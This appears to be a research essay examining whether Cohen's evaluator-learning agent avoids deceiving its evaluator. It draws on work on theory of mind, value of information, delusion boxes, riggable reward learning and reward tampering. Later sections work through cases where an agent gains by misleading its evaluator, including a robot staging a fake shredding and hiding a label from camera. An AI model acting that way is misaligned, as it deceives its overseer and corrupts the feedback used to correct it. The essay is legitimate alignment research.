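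From right to left, the observer starts with probabilities for the person's initial beliefs B₀, his desires D and the situation S. She then works out what he would perceive (P), how that would change his beliefs to B₁, and how likely he would then be to take the action. On the left, B stands for both B₀ and B₁. Cohen's update has the same structure, with a reported number instead of the action.

In their main experiment, participants watched animations of a student looking for lunch. There are three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots, one of them hidden behind a building. In one animation, the student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he most wanted Mexican food, though no Mexican truck was there, and that he had expected to find it behind the building.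 His view of the hidden spot plays the same role as the observation that reveals G. Before he looks, he might be hoping for either the Lebanese or the Mexican truck.

Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenarios. The correlation between the model's predictions and their average ratings was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. Removing parts of the model made it worse:

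| Model | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Formula based only on movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The first comparison matters most here. A model that doesn't allow for false beliefs infers the wrong desires as well as the wrong beliefs, which is the mistake Cohen's agent is meant to avoid. In the last row, a formula that uses only the direction the student moves, with ten weights fitted to the participants' answers, predicted their belief ratings about as well as the full model did. So the figure of 0.78 is weaker evidence that people reason about beliefs in this way than it first appears.

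The 2011 paper reports similar correlations, 0.90 and 0.76, but it also had 78 scenarios, five of them irrational, and 16 usable participants. The two papers probably analyse the same ratings, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

In another experiment, Baker and colleagues told participants that a person preferred food cart A to B and B to C, but hid the carts from them. The participants had to use the person's path to work out where each cart was. Over 19 scenarios, the model's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement formula. Because the person's desires were known, his behaviour revealed his beliefs, which in turn revealed where the carts were.

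These experiments compare a model with people's opinions about cartoon figures. The figures have no real desires, so the results can't show that people infer desires correctly. But they do suggest that we share the normative assumptions that people plan fairly sensibly, dislike unnecessary effort and update their beliefs on what they see. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to what people mean when they talk about one another's beliefs, again by inferring goals, beliefs and plans together from actions.

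### Crediting feedback to what the evaluator thought she saw

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, ask how much we can learn about a person's values if we already know how she forms beliefs. Their starting example is a simulated robot hand that people trained to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes gave positive feedback because they thought the hand had grasped the ball, when the hand was only in front of it. A system that takes this feedback at face value learns to put the hand in front of the ball. If the system knew what the evaluators believed, it could attribute the feedback to grasping, the behaviour they thought they were praising.

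In their model, the evaluator cares about certain features of what happened, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Each course of events ξ has a true list of feature strengths, λ(ξ). After an observation o, the evaluator has a list ε(o) of the strengths she believes were present. If R(ω) is how much she likes feature ω, then

- the true value of ξ is the sum of λ(ξ)(ω) × R(ω) over all features;
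- her feedback on o is the sum of ε(o)(ω) × R(ω).

The same R appears in both. The learner knows λ and ε, so it can look for values of R that explain her feedback and use them to score what really happened.

Their example is a girl called Alice, who rates four stories. Each has known amounts of rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
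|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The four equations have one solution: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear telling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. With these values, a writer could predict how much the child would like any other story. The three ratings without story 3 would be enough if we knew in advance that children who like scariness dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

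The method fails when a change in R would leave all her feedback the same but alter the true value of something that could happen. Lang and Forré call the set of all such changes in value the ambiguity, and call the belief model "complete" if the set contains only zero. The model is complete if the true feature list of every possible course of events is a weighted sum of the lists she has believed at some time. If nothing is known about R beforehand, the model is complete only if this condition holds.

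They illustrate a failure with an evaluator who reviews computer code. Only one of the programs has a security vulnerability, and she doesn't notice it. She therefore never believes that a program has a vulnerability, so her feedback is compatible with her placing any value on vulnerabilities, including a positive one. A system trained on this feedback might learn to write vulnerable code on purpose. Adding a program whose vulnerability she does notice fixes the problem. She still misjudges the earlier program, but the system can now infer how she values vulnerabilities and score both programs correctly.

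That is more encouraging than the example with G and B, where the agent needed the evaluator to see the actual state. Here she can stay wrong about a particular case, as long as the agent knows she is wrong about it and has seen her judge the same feature somewhere else. If the cleaning robot knew what its evaluator believed about every other room, it would need to show her dirt under a rug only once to learn what she thinks of hidden dirt.

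Lang and Forré say it is unrealistic, though, to assume that the learner knows the evaluator's beliefs. They show that a learner can also succeed with a different model of her beliefs, as long as it "covers" the true one. A model does this if, for any values she might have, it can reproduce both her feedback and the true value of everything that could happen. If the model is also complete, whatever the learner infers from it will be correct.

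A broader model may leave more ambiguity. In another of their examples, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and can press a button. The evaluator looks from below, so she can't tell the top row from the bottom one. If the learner allows that she might value pressing at 1 in one position and at −1 in its mirror image, her feedback can't rule out her having these values, because she finds the two positions equally likely whatever she sees and the values cancel. This is much the same difficulty as with G and B. It disappears if the learner assumes that she doesn't care which way up the scene is.

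Lang and Forré suggest building covering models out of large pretrained AI systems, which may already represent most of the concepts people use, but they haven't tested this. Their theory also shows that, for any evaluator, a model with a single feature called "goodness" can represent both her actual values and her feedback. However, we would already have to know what she values to write that model down.

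### Who chooses the likelihood?

These methods all need a likelihood, which gives the probability of a piece of evidence under each utility function. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to this in a discussion of michaelcohen's post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* (2023). He wrote that the likelihood "is arbitrary and not a fact about the world", so designers cannot make sure they get it right. He also doubted that they could specify a set of utility functions guaranteed to include the true one.

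Cohen replied, without much confidence, that he could imagine an efficient algorithm that approximated an agent with the truth among its hypotheses. He accepted the point about likelihoods but wasn't convinced that the difficulty was prohibitive. He said the designers would need a likelihood that the agent couldn't game, and the agent would need to understand the true utility function well by the time it stopped learning much, which he thought might mean being able to identify the best policy. Shah answered that this was too strict, since a household robot needn't find the ideal cleaning schedule as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

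Shah's objection seems right as far as it goes, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem proves it. Cohen's reply doesn't refute it but raises the more useful question of how much error an agent can tolerate. In the example with G and B, an agent that knows the utility function can mistake p₁ for p₂ without harm, but an agent that mistakes u₁ for u₂ will pursue the wrong state.

A slightly wrong likelihood can cause that second mistake. Suppose the state is plainly G, and an evaluator who wants B types 1 by accident. The agent believes that only someone who wants G could have done this, so it permanently rules out u₂. When she types 0 the next time, all its remaining hypotheses give that reward probability zero, and Bayes' rule is undefined. Allowing for a one per cent rate of typing errors would fix this, because the agent would then give u₁ a probability of 0.99 after the 1 and return to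 0.5 after the 0. Cohen's full construction doesn't allow for typing errors. It includes a great many priors, so the agent could still update, but it would have to attribute her error to some peculiar belief about the world.

Another critic of Cohen's work argued that "the evaluator" is too vague a concept to build on. Cohen answered that nobody needs to define the evaluator, because a real person can type in the rewards. The same critic complained that people can't agree on what it means to deceive a less capable evaluator. Cohen replied that the agent's design never mentions deception, so a poor definition could spoil an argument about the agent without changing what the agent does.

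Cohen is right on both points about how the agent works, but the vagueness returns when the agent interprets the rewards, because it assumes that they come from one person with one prior and one utility function. Suppose two people take turns at the keyboard, one who wants G and one who wants B, and everyone can see that the state is G. The rewards alternate between 1 and 0. Cohen's utility functions can score sequences of states in any computable way, so this pattern perfectly fits an imaginary person who wants G after an odd number of steps and B after an even number. The agent's only objective is the utility of the whole sequence up to its horizon, so an agent that settled on this explanation would work entirely for whichever person was due at the keyboard on the last step.

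## Why would the agent want its evaluator to be well informed?

In the example with states G and B, the agent couldn't work out what the evaluator wanted until both of them saw the state. That gave the agent a reason to show it to her. *Not Deceiving the Evaluator* turns this kind of reason into a conjecture that the agent does not try to deceive its evaluator. Cohen makes the claim cautiously, presenting the design as one for which he hasn't found a form of deception that the agent would obviously gain from. He supports the conjecture with a short argument and no proof. Spelled out, the argument is:

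1. The agent's payoff depends on which states occur, and not on the rewards.
2. The more the observations reveal about the state, the more the rewards reveal about the utility function.
3. An agent that knows more about the utility function can choose better actions.

The agent therefore has an interest in giving the evaluator observations that make her less uncertain about the state.

The claim about payoffs is true by construction, because the agent's objective adds up the utilities of states that really occur. The claim about better choices, which Cohen leaves unstated, is a theorem of decision theory. Nobody has proved the middle claim. It holds in the G and B example and seems plausible in general, but it has exceptions. The conclusion is also weaker than the conjecture, since an agent with some reason to inform its evaluator could have a stronger reason to mislead her.

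### Why knowing more leads to better choices

The statistician I. J. Good published the standard proof in 1967. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on little evidence is correct relative to that evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through Good's proof and traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

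Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the theorem with a race between two horses, A and B, which seem equally likely to win. A bet on either horse wins $1 if that horse wins and loses $2 otherwise. Rain and sun are equally likely, and an accurate weather forecast is free. Horse A has a 3/4 chance of winning in rain, and horse B has a 3/4 chance in sun. Each figure below is the chance of the forecast multiplied by the average payoff after it.

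| | Forecast of rain | Forecast of sun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on A | 0.125 | −0.625 | −0.5 |
| Bet on B | −0.625 | 0.125 | −0.5 |
| Don't bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who chooses before hearing the forecast has to pick a single row, and the best row is worth 0. Hearing the forecast first lets them pick the best figure in each column, for a total of 0.25. Picking column by column can never do worse than picking a row, because they can still pick the same row in every column. This argument works for any number of actions and signals. The gain is zero only if one row is at least as good as the others in every column.

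The proof assumes that the information is free, that the same options remain open afterwards, and that the person is certain she will update by Bayes' rule. Neth argues that people shouldn't be certain of this, and that someone who fears misreading the evidence can rationally refuse to look at it. This doubt doesn't arise for Cohen's agent, because it chooses its whole policy at the start and its plan for each reward already follows Bayes' rule.

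As Neth also mentions, Good later found that the argument fails when one person decides whether somebody else should learn more before choosing. If the two start with different probabilities, the evidence may lead the other person to a choice that the first expects to be worse. Cohen's agent also decides what somebody else sees, but the evaluator only reports a number, and the agent makes the choices that affect the world. The theorem therefore applies to what the agent learns from her rewards, though it doesn't settle whether showing her more would make those rewards more informative.

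### What the agent would pay to show her the state

We can use our G and B example to calculate how much utility the agent would give up to inform the evaluator. Suppose the agent will choose G or B for one final step, and the evaluator's utility is 1 if she gets the state she wants in that step and 0 otherwise. As before, the agent starts with a probability of 0.25 for each pair of utility function and prior. If she never sees the state, her rewards leave the agent's probability for u₁ at 0.5, so either choice has an expected utility of 0.5. If the agent first shows her the state, one reward reveals what she wants and the agent can choose correctly, for a utility of 1. It would therefore give up any amount of utility below 0.5 to show her the state. If the final choice lasted for ten steps, each worth 1, it would give up any amount below 5.

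How much expected value the agent would give up to show the evaluator the state depends on how much the agent already knows. Tamuz (2026), in *The Value and Cost of Information*, analyses decisions in which the aim is to match one of two unknown possibilities. If the agent gives one of them a probability of q, its best choice is worth q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. The graph of this value against q is a V with its lowest point at 0.5. Evidence moves q up or down without changing its average, and because the graph is V-shaped, these movements either raise the average value of the best choice or leave it unchanged. An agent that already gives u₁ a probability of 0.9 can expect 0.9 without more evidence, so it would give up at most 0.1 to show her the state.

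Giving the evaluator a poor view of the state is worth less to the agent, at least at first. Suppose the agent can only show the evaluator a blurred photograph that is right 75 per cent of the time, and the photograph appears to show G. Evaluators who want G then report 1 with probability 0.96 if they expected G and 0.25 if they expected B. For evaluators who want B, the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.75. A single reward of 1 raises the agent's probability for u₁ from 0.5 to about 0.61, so the photograph is worth about 0.11 to an agent that will see only one reward.

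With more rewards, the photograph becomes much more useful. The four probabilities are now all different, so a patient agent could eventually tell the evaluators apart and would do almost as well as if it had shown the evaluator the state. Cohen's argument therefore gives such an agent good reason to show her some evidence, but little reason to make sure she sees everything.

Informing her has no value when the agent has no choices left to make, as at its horizon, or when the same action is best under every utility function it still considers possible. If some third state, C, had a value of 2 under both u₁ and u₂, the agent would choose C whatever she reported. An agent that has already learned her utility function is also in this position, so even a slight disadvantage to informing her would be enough to stop it. This reason for keeping the evaluator informed is therefore likely to weaken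 over a long task, as the agent learns more about her utility function.

### What counts as better informed

To check whether better observations lead to more informative rewards, we need to know when one observation is better than another. The usual definition comes from the mathematicians Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, and the statistician David Blackwell built on their work. Blackwell defines an experiment as a set of probabilities for the possible signals in each state. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he uses their definition, by which one experiment is more informative than another if, whatever the available actions and losses, a person using the first can achieve every result that she could achieve with the second.

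Blackwell found a way to compare experiments without checking every possible decision. One experiment is more informative than another if we can reproduce the second's signals by adding noise to the first's, where the noise doesn't depend on the state. Economists call the noisier version a garbling. A person with the better signal can do at least as well in any decision, because she can add the noise herself and then do whatever she would have done with the worse signal. Blackwell's 1951 paper also proves the converse for two states, that if one experiment is at least as good for every decision, adding noise to it can reproduce the other. He later extended this to any finite number of states.

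QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* includes an example that we can restate as a test with three results. The test points to the true state 60 per cent of the time, points to the wrong state 10 per cent of the time, and is unclear the other 30 per cent. If we toss a coin whenever the result is unclear, we get a signal that is right 75 per cent of the time, like the blurred photograph. Nobody can recover the three-result test from this signal alone, because adding noise only pulls beliefs back towards the starting point. Starting from even odds, the three-result test can raise someone's belief in a state to 0.86, but the coin-toss version can raise it only to 0.75.

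Many experiments can't be ranked in this way. Suppose a camera proves that the state is G in half the cases where it is G, and otherwise shows nothing. If an observer starts at even odds, the camera would move her belief in G to 1 or 1/3, while the blurred photograph would move it to 0.75 or 0.25. Only the camera can make her certain of G, but only the photograph can lower her belief to 0.25, so neither is a garbling of the other. If the agent has to choose which one the evaluator sees, Cohen's argument doesn't determine which would make her better informed.

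Even when one observation is clearly better, it may lead to less informative rewards. Evidence makes the evaluator less uncertain on average by her own probabilities, but not necessarily by the agent's. Suppose, in another example of ours, that the agent knows she gives G a probability of 0.9, while it gives G only 0.1. With no further evidence, the agent can correctly identify her utility function from a single reward 90 per cent of the time. The agent could show her a photograph that is right 90 per cent of the time, which it expects to show B with probability 0.82. If the photograph shows B, her probability for G falls to 0.5, and the agent can learn nothing from her rewards about what she wants. Overall, with the photograph, the agent would identify her utility function from one reward only about 59 per cent of the time. It would do better to show her nothing, or to show her the state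 itself.

Showing her the state isn't always best either, because her rewards then reflect only how she values that state. Before anyone looked outside, the agent could distinguish Ann, who values £10 at 1 in any weather, from Cara, who values it at 1 in rain and 3 in dry weather. Once both can see that it is raining, each reports 1 every time. An agent that will have to serve one of them on a dry day has lost some useful evidence, unless it collected enough rewards before she looked. This problem doesn't arise in the G and B example, because the value of one state determines the value of the other.

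### When the agent and the evaluator disagree about the state

Disagreement about the state can give an agent another reason to provide information. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) consider two people who start with different beliefs about the state and will see the same evidence. Each expects the evidence to bring the other's belief closer, on average, to their own current belief, and expects evidence that is more informative in Blackwell's sense to bring it closer still.

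As an example of our own, suppose the agent gives G a probability of 0.8 and the evaluator gives it 0.2. They are about to see a signal that is right 75 per cent of the time. If it points to G, her belief will rise to 0.43, and if it points to B, her belief will fall to 0.08. The agent expects it to point to G with a probability of 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. It therefore expects her belief to average

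0.65 × 0.43 + 0.35 × 0.08 ≈ 0.31

She expects the signal to point to G with a probability of only 0.35, so by her own reckoning the average is still 0.2.

| What they both see | Evaluator's later belief in G, as the agent expects it | Average gap the agent expects between them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| A signal that is right 75% of the time | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| A signal that is right 90% of the time | 0.52 | 0.28 |
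| The state itself | 0.80 | 0 |

The proof relies on the fact that both parties see the same evidence, so they multiply their odds by the same factor. The agent starts with odds of 4 to 1 on G and the evaluator with odds of 1 to 4, so her odds will always be one-sixteenth of the agent's. If the agent's later belief is x, hers must be

x / (16 − 15x)

The graph of this formula curves upwards, so the average rises when better evidence spreads the agent's own belief more widely around 0.8. If the agent had started with the lower belief, the graph would curve downwards and the average would fall towards the agent's view.

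The result holds on average, but a particular piece of evidence can widen a disagreement. If two people give G probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, a signal that points to G and is right 75 per cent of the time raises both probabilities, to 0.75 and 0.25, but widens the gap between them from 0.4 to 0.5.

In its simplest form, the theorem requires two possible states and two parties who are both uncertain at the start. They must know each other's priors, update by Bayes' rule and agree on how likely each signal is in each state. With more than two states, the theorem needs further conditions. The states must have a ranking in which the ratio of one person's probability to the other's rises steadily from the lowest state to the highest. The signals must also have a ranking, in which higher signals favour higher states. The theorem then covers the average of any quantity that never falls as the state's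 rank rises. Kartik and colleagues give examples in which one of these conditions fails and a person expects evidence to push the other's estimate further away from the person's own.

Cohen's universal world W meets some of these requirements. In W, a disagreement about whether a camera is reliable is a disagreement about the starting state, so the agent and the evaluator automatically agree on how likely each observation is in each state. The agent doesn't know the evaluator's prior, but if it thinks her prior is unrelated to the true state, it can apply the theorem to each possible prior and average the results. The ranking requirement is harder to meet, because W has infinitely many states that differ in many ways at once, and there is no reason to expect two priors over them to be related as the theorem requires.

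Where the theorem applies, the agent needn't be right about the state. A confident but mistaken agent has the same reason to show the evaluator the evidence as a confident agent that is right, and the evidence will then tend to correct the mistaken agent.

### How disagreement motivates gathering evidence

The theorem describes how the agent expects the evaluator's beliefs to change, but the agent also needs a reason to care about them. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) study an adviser who has such a reason. A decision maker must choose a number as close as possible to an unknown true value, and she and her adviser each have a loss equal to the square of the error. They want the same thing but start with different best guesses, and each knows the other's. The adviser can search for evidence, and the more effort he makes, the more likely he is to find it.

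Suppose her best guess is 0 and his is 2, each with a variance of 1, and the evidence would be a measurement of the true value with an error variance of 1. Each of them would then settle halfway between their own guess and the measurement. If she is sure to see whatever he finds, he has two things to gain from finding it:

- The remaining variance falls from 1 to 0.5, which is worth 0.5 to him.
- The gap between her choice and the one he thinks best falls from 2 to 1. Since losses are squared, this is worth 4 − 1 = 3.

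An adviser who agreed with the decision maker from the start would gain only the 0.5. Che and Kartik call the other part of the gain the persuasion motive, and show that advisers work harder to find evidence when their opinions differ more from the decision maker's.

The drawback is that an adviser who sees the evidence first may keep it to himself. He can't falsify it in this model, but he can claim to have found nothing. If she would respond to that by choosing 0, he would hide a measurement of −2, because after seeing it he would think 0 is best, and revealing it would lead her to choose −1. He would reveal a measurement of −6, because it would convince him too that she should choose a number well below 0. A sensible decision maker anticipates this, so when he reports nothing, she suspects that he is hiding a low measurement and chooses a number below 0. That gives him another reason to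 look for evidence he can show her. Che and Kartik find that, on balance, she does better with an adviser who disagrees with her slightly than with one who shares her opinion.

An adviser who shares the evaluator's opinion but wants her to choose a number higher than the true value has no persuasion motive. He doesn't expect the evidence to move her in his favour on average, so he has no more reason to look for it than an adviser without that bias, provided she will see whatever he finds.

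Cohen's agent can't hide a measurement, because the evaluator sees every observation it sees, but it can avoid actions that would produce unwelcome evidence. A more important difference is that Cohen's agent makes the decisions itself. Che and Kartik show that an adviser loses the motive to persuade if the decision maker lets him choose the number, because there is no longer anyone to persuade. Likewise, Cohen's agent chooses every action, and the evaluator's beliefs affect only her rewards, so it gains nothing by persuading her unless that makes her rewards more informative. If she could overrule or stop the agent, it would have a reason to care what she believes even after it had learned everything it needed to know about her values.

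## When would the agent still mislead its evaluator?

An agent that maximises reward has a reason to mislead whoever gives the reward. Cohen's agent lacks this reason because its objective counts only the states that actually occur. But it still needs rewards as evidence of what the evaluator wants, which can give it a different reason to mislead her.

### Delusion boxes

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers a hypothetical agent that can install a filter, called a "delusion box", over its own senses. Everything the agent receives from the world passes through the box, and the agent writes the box's program. If the agent maximises reward, its reward also comes through the box, so it can program the box to show it the highest possible reward, 1, at every step.

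The agent may not be sure that such a box exists. Suppose it thinks the box exists with probability P and expects an average reward of r̄ if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, assuming the agent would earn full reward in any world without a box. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will use the box once P exceeds 1 / (2 − r̄), if not before. An agent that expects to earn 0.5 without using the box will therefore use it by the time it is about 67 per cent sure the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 will do so by about 91 per cent.

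Ring and Orseau argue that an agent whose goal is to see a particular thing would also use the box, and so would an agent that tries to predict its next observation. They make an exception for an agent that seeks knowledge, because it learns little from images it has programmed itself. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that these arguments, though written in a formal style, are not complete proofs.

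A delusion box changes what an agent sees without changing the state, so it adds nothing to the utility that Cohen's agent tries to maximise. One reader of *Not Deceiving the Evaluator* asked how this agent could deceive anyone, since the evaluator sees its every action, including switching on the box. Cohen answered that the agent could exploit the evaluator's prior. Experience leaves a person with some very specific convictions, such as that nobody would ever manufacture everything she sees. If the agent knew that one of the evaluator's convictions was mistaken, it could choose actions that she would misinterpret.

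### A deception the agent turns down

Cohen gave an example in which a reward maximiser would benefit from such a mistake. The agent is almost sure that it is in state A and that it knows the evaluator's utility function, which adds up the values of the states visited. State C is worth 10 per step. State BC looks exactly like C but is worth −1. State A″ looks like A, but the action "delude" has no effect there. The evaluator gives A″ a probability of 8/9 and A a probability of 1/9.

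Suppose the agent deludes, attempts to reach C, and then stays where it is. It ends up in BC, and both parties see what looks like C. The evaluator thinks the delusion probably did nothing, so she gives C a probability of 4/5 and BC a probability of 1/5. Her rewards average 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7.8 per step, while the true utility is −1 per step.

We reconstructed the chances of success from these figures. For her to reach a probability of 4/5, she must be twice as likely to see C if they started in A as if they started in A″. In the simplest case, an ordinary attempt reaches C half the time and state B, worth −1, the other half, while an attempt after a working delusion always leads to BC. If the agent doesn't delude her, it can stay whenever it reaches C and move on to a state worth 0 whenever it reaches B.

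| Plan | Average reward per step | Average true utility per step |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt, then stay only if C appears | about 5 | about 5 |
| Delude, attempt, then stay | 7.8 | −1 |

Cohen's agent would choose the honest attempt, whereas a reward maximiser with the same beliefs would choose to delude the evaluator. Cohen adds that the agent can make this choice without being sure of the utility function, as long as BC is bad under many of the utility functions it considers possible and the evaluator thought a state like BC unlikely from the start. The agent may also learn less by misleading her, because if she thinks they are in a different state, her rewards may be poor evidence about the states it can actually reach.

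But in this example the agent has almost nothing left to learn about her values, so all it could gain by misleading her is a higher reward, which it doesn't want. To test the conjecture properly, we need a case in which misleading her would give the agent information.

### Staging a scene to learn what she wants

This example is ours, not Cohen's. An office robot has to decide what to do with a box of old letters. Shredding them is worth either +10 or −10 to the evaluator, which the robot thinks are equally likely, and keeping them is worth 0. The room has two machines that look identical. The robot is sure that the left one is a scanner, which drops the letters unharmed into a closed tray, and that the right one is a shredder. The evaluator thinks with probability 0.9 that the left one is the shredder, perhaps because she remembers the room from before someone swapped the machines.

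If the robot leaves the letters alone, she reports 0 whatever she would have wanted, so it learns nothing about what she wants. If it shreds them without knowing what she wants, the expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0. But it can also put them through the scanner while she watches. They both see the same action and images, but she assigns probability 0.9 to the letters being gone.

Nine times out of ten, the history she draws from her posterior is one in which the robot has destroyed the letters, and her reward of +10 or −10 reveals the sign. Otherwise she reports 0. The robot then takes the letters out of the tray and shreds them only if she reported +10. The plan is worth

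½ × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5

compared with 0 for leaving the letters alone. If the robot can wait for a second reward before deciding, the plan is worth 4.95.

The plan works better the more mistaken she is. If she assigns probability q to the left-hand machine being the shredder, one reward is worth 5q to the robot. A label reading "scanner" would reduce q to zero, so when q is 0.9, the robot would give up anything worth less than 4.5 to keep the label off camera. In the example with states G and B, by contrast, the agent was willing to give something up to show her the truth.

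The agent learns from her rewards only about states she thinks have occurred. With G and B, the agent could show her the actual state before making its choice, but here she can't correctly believe that the letters are gone until it is too late to save them. The agent wants informative rewards, and it can get them sooner by giving her a false belief than by waiting for a true one.

Cohen's universal world includes this office, and his set of possible priors includes hers, so his construction allows the example. The conjecture is therefore false as a claim about every situation. Staging a scene also appears to be the kind of obviously profitable deception that Cohen hadn't found. But it is worthwhile only if the agent knows of a mistake it can exploit and has no better way to learn what she wants. If the box held a hundred letters of equal value, the robot could shred one and show her the strips.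 That would reveal the sign and reduce utility by at most 0.1, so the honest plan would be worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−0.1) = 4.95.

### Asking her, or making deception costly

Cohen's agent can't learn what the evaluator wants by asking her, because it interprets every reward as the utility of what she thinks has happened. If it displayed the question "Shall I shred these?" and she typed 10 to mean yes, it would conclude that she was pleased with events so far.

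Suppose we add a way for her to answer questions. A free and reliable answer would be worth 5, so the robot would prefer asking to staging a scene and taking one reward, which is worth 4.5. If asking took up enough of her time to reduce its value by 0.6, it would be worth only 4.4, and the robot would go back to staging the scene. It would also do so if she were bad at predicting her own reactions. An answer that is right 90 per cent of the time is worth only ½ × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10) = 4, and it would have to be right 95 per cent of the time to match the staged scene. Giving the agent a good way to ask therefore removes the incentive to mislead her in many cases, but the agent will still mislead her when it expects that to be worth more than asking.

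Another reply is that people dislike being misled, so the evaluator's utility function should already penalise the plan. Some of the utility functions that Cohen's agent considers penalise staged scenes. If the robot gives a probability of 0.5 to a penalty of 10, the plan is worth 4.5 − 5 = −0.5, and the robot leaves the letters alone. If shredding them were worth +1,000 or −1,000, the plan would be worth 450 − 5 = 445, and the robot would go ahead.

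The agent also has to learn about this penalty from rewards, which is difficult when its deceptions succeed. An evaluator who is sure that the letters are gone can't report how she feels about being tricked. If q is 0.9, she has a one in ten chance of drawing the true history and reporting her annoyance. The agent may learn more if she later finds the letters in the tray, but only after it has misled her.

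### Why the agent cannot choose what it learns

Staging a scene misleads the evaluator about the letters, but it doesn't let the robot steer its own conclusions about her values. The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that she wants the letters shredded. The scene has a 45% chance of moving this probability to 1, a 45% chance of moving it to 0, and a 10% chance of leaving it at 0.5. The average is still 0.5, as it must be for an agent that updates by Bayes' rule.

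Other designs lack this protection. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* illustrates the problem with a child who asks a parent which career to value. Becoming a banker is worth 10 if the child learns to value banking, and becoming a doctor is worth only 1 if the child learns to value medicine. Whichever parent the child asks settles the question. The paper distinguishes three kinds of learning process:

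- A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function is a fact about the environment, and learning only reveals it. This is the case if the child knows that the parents agree but not what they will say.
- A process is *unriggable* if the reward function the learner expects to end up with, averaged over what may happen, is the same under every policy. This is the case if each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other.
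- A process is *riggable* if the learner's policy can change that average. This is the case if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", because the child can then choose a career by choosing whom to ask.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but an unriggable process can still lead to bad outcomes. In the paper's chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it gets rewarded for losing, without changing which side it will play. The process is unriggable because rewarding a white win and rewarding a black win each still have a probability of one half. But the agent will choose to reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

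A riggable process can also make the agent accept a loss that is certain under every reward function. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whatever the right career is. The child still asks her, because the resulting reward of 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father.

The paper tests these ideas in a small grid, where a simulated agent can collect money (worth 10 to a banker) or a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor) and loses 0.1 at each step. The father is closer than the mother, but the mother's answer is correct by stipulation. The experiment compares a standard agent with a "counterfactual" agent, which assumes the correct reward function is whatever the mother would say if asked.

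| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Value it expects | Value by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, though it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids asking and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father because he is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
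| The same as each other, but unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the standard agent knows what it would learn and refuses to learn it. Cohen's agent wouldn't do this because its learning is, in the paper's terms, uninfluenceable. The office robot's learning is also uninfluenceable, but the robot still stages the scene because the definitions don't limit what an agent leads its evaluator to believe about the state.

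### When the agent can alter its evaluator

So far, the evaluator has been outside the world, so the agent couldn't reach her. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a model in which the agent can interfere with the rewards she gives. The evaluator, who has a fixed utility function, sees the state and gives an "inner reward", such as 1 for a win at chess and −1 for a loss. This number passes through a "self-delusion function", which is part of the state, before it reaches the agent. If the agent has rewired its sensor to read 1, it receives 1 even when the evaluator gives −1.

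If Cohen's agent understood that the rewired sensor would read 1 under every utility function, it would have no reason to use the sensor, because it would learn nothing from it. But Cohen's construction has no hypotheses in which anything interferes with the rewards. Suppose that in the G and B example, when the state is plainly G, the agent accidentally knocks the evaluator's desk and jams her keyboard so that it enters 1 at every step. The agent will become certain that she wants G, even if she wants B. Although the agent had no reason to jam the keyboard on purpose, nothing in its hypotheses gave it a reason to avoid doing so by accident.

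*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers agents that leave the reward function alone but feed it false information. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its satellite navigation, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. In another, a highly capable system builds a delusion box around both itself and its reward function. If a person supplies the reward, the system would have to build a false world around her. Cohen's agent wouldn't do that to get high rewards, but the scanner is a small version of such a world, built to obtain evidence.

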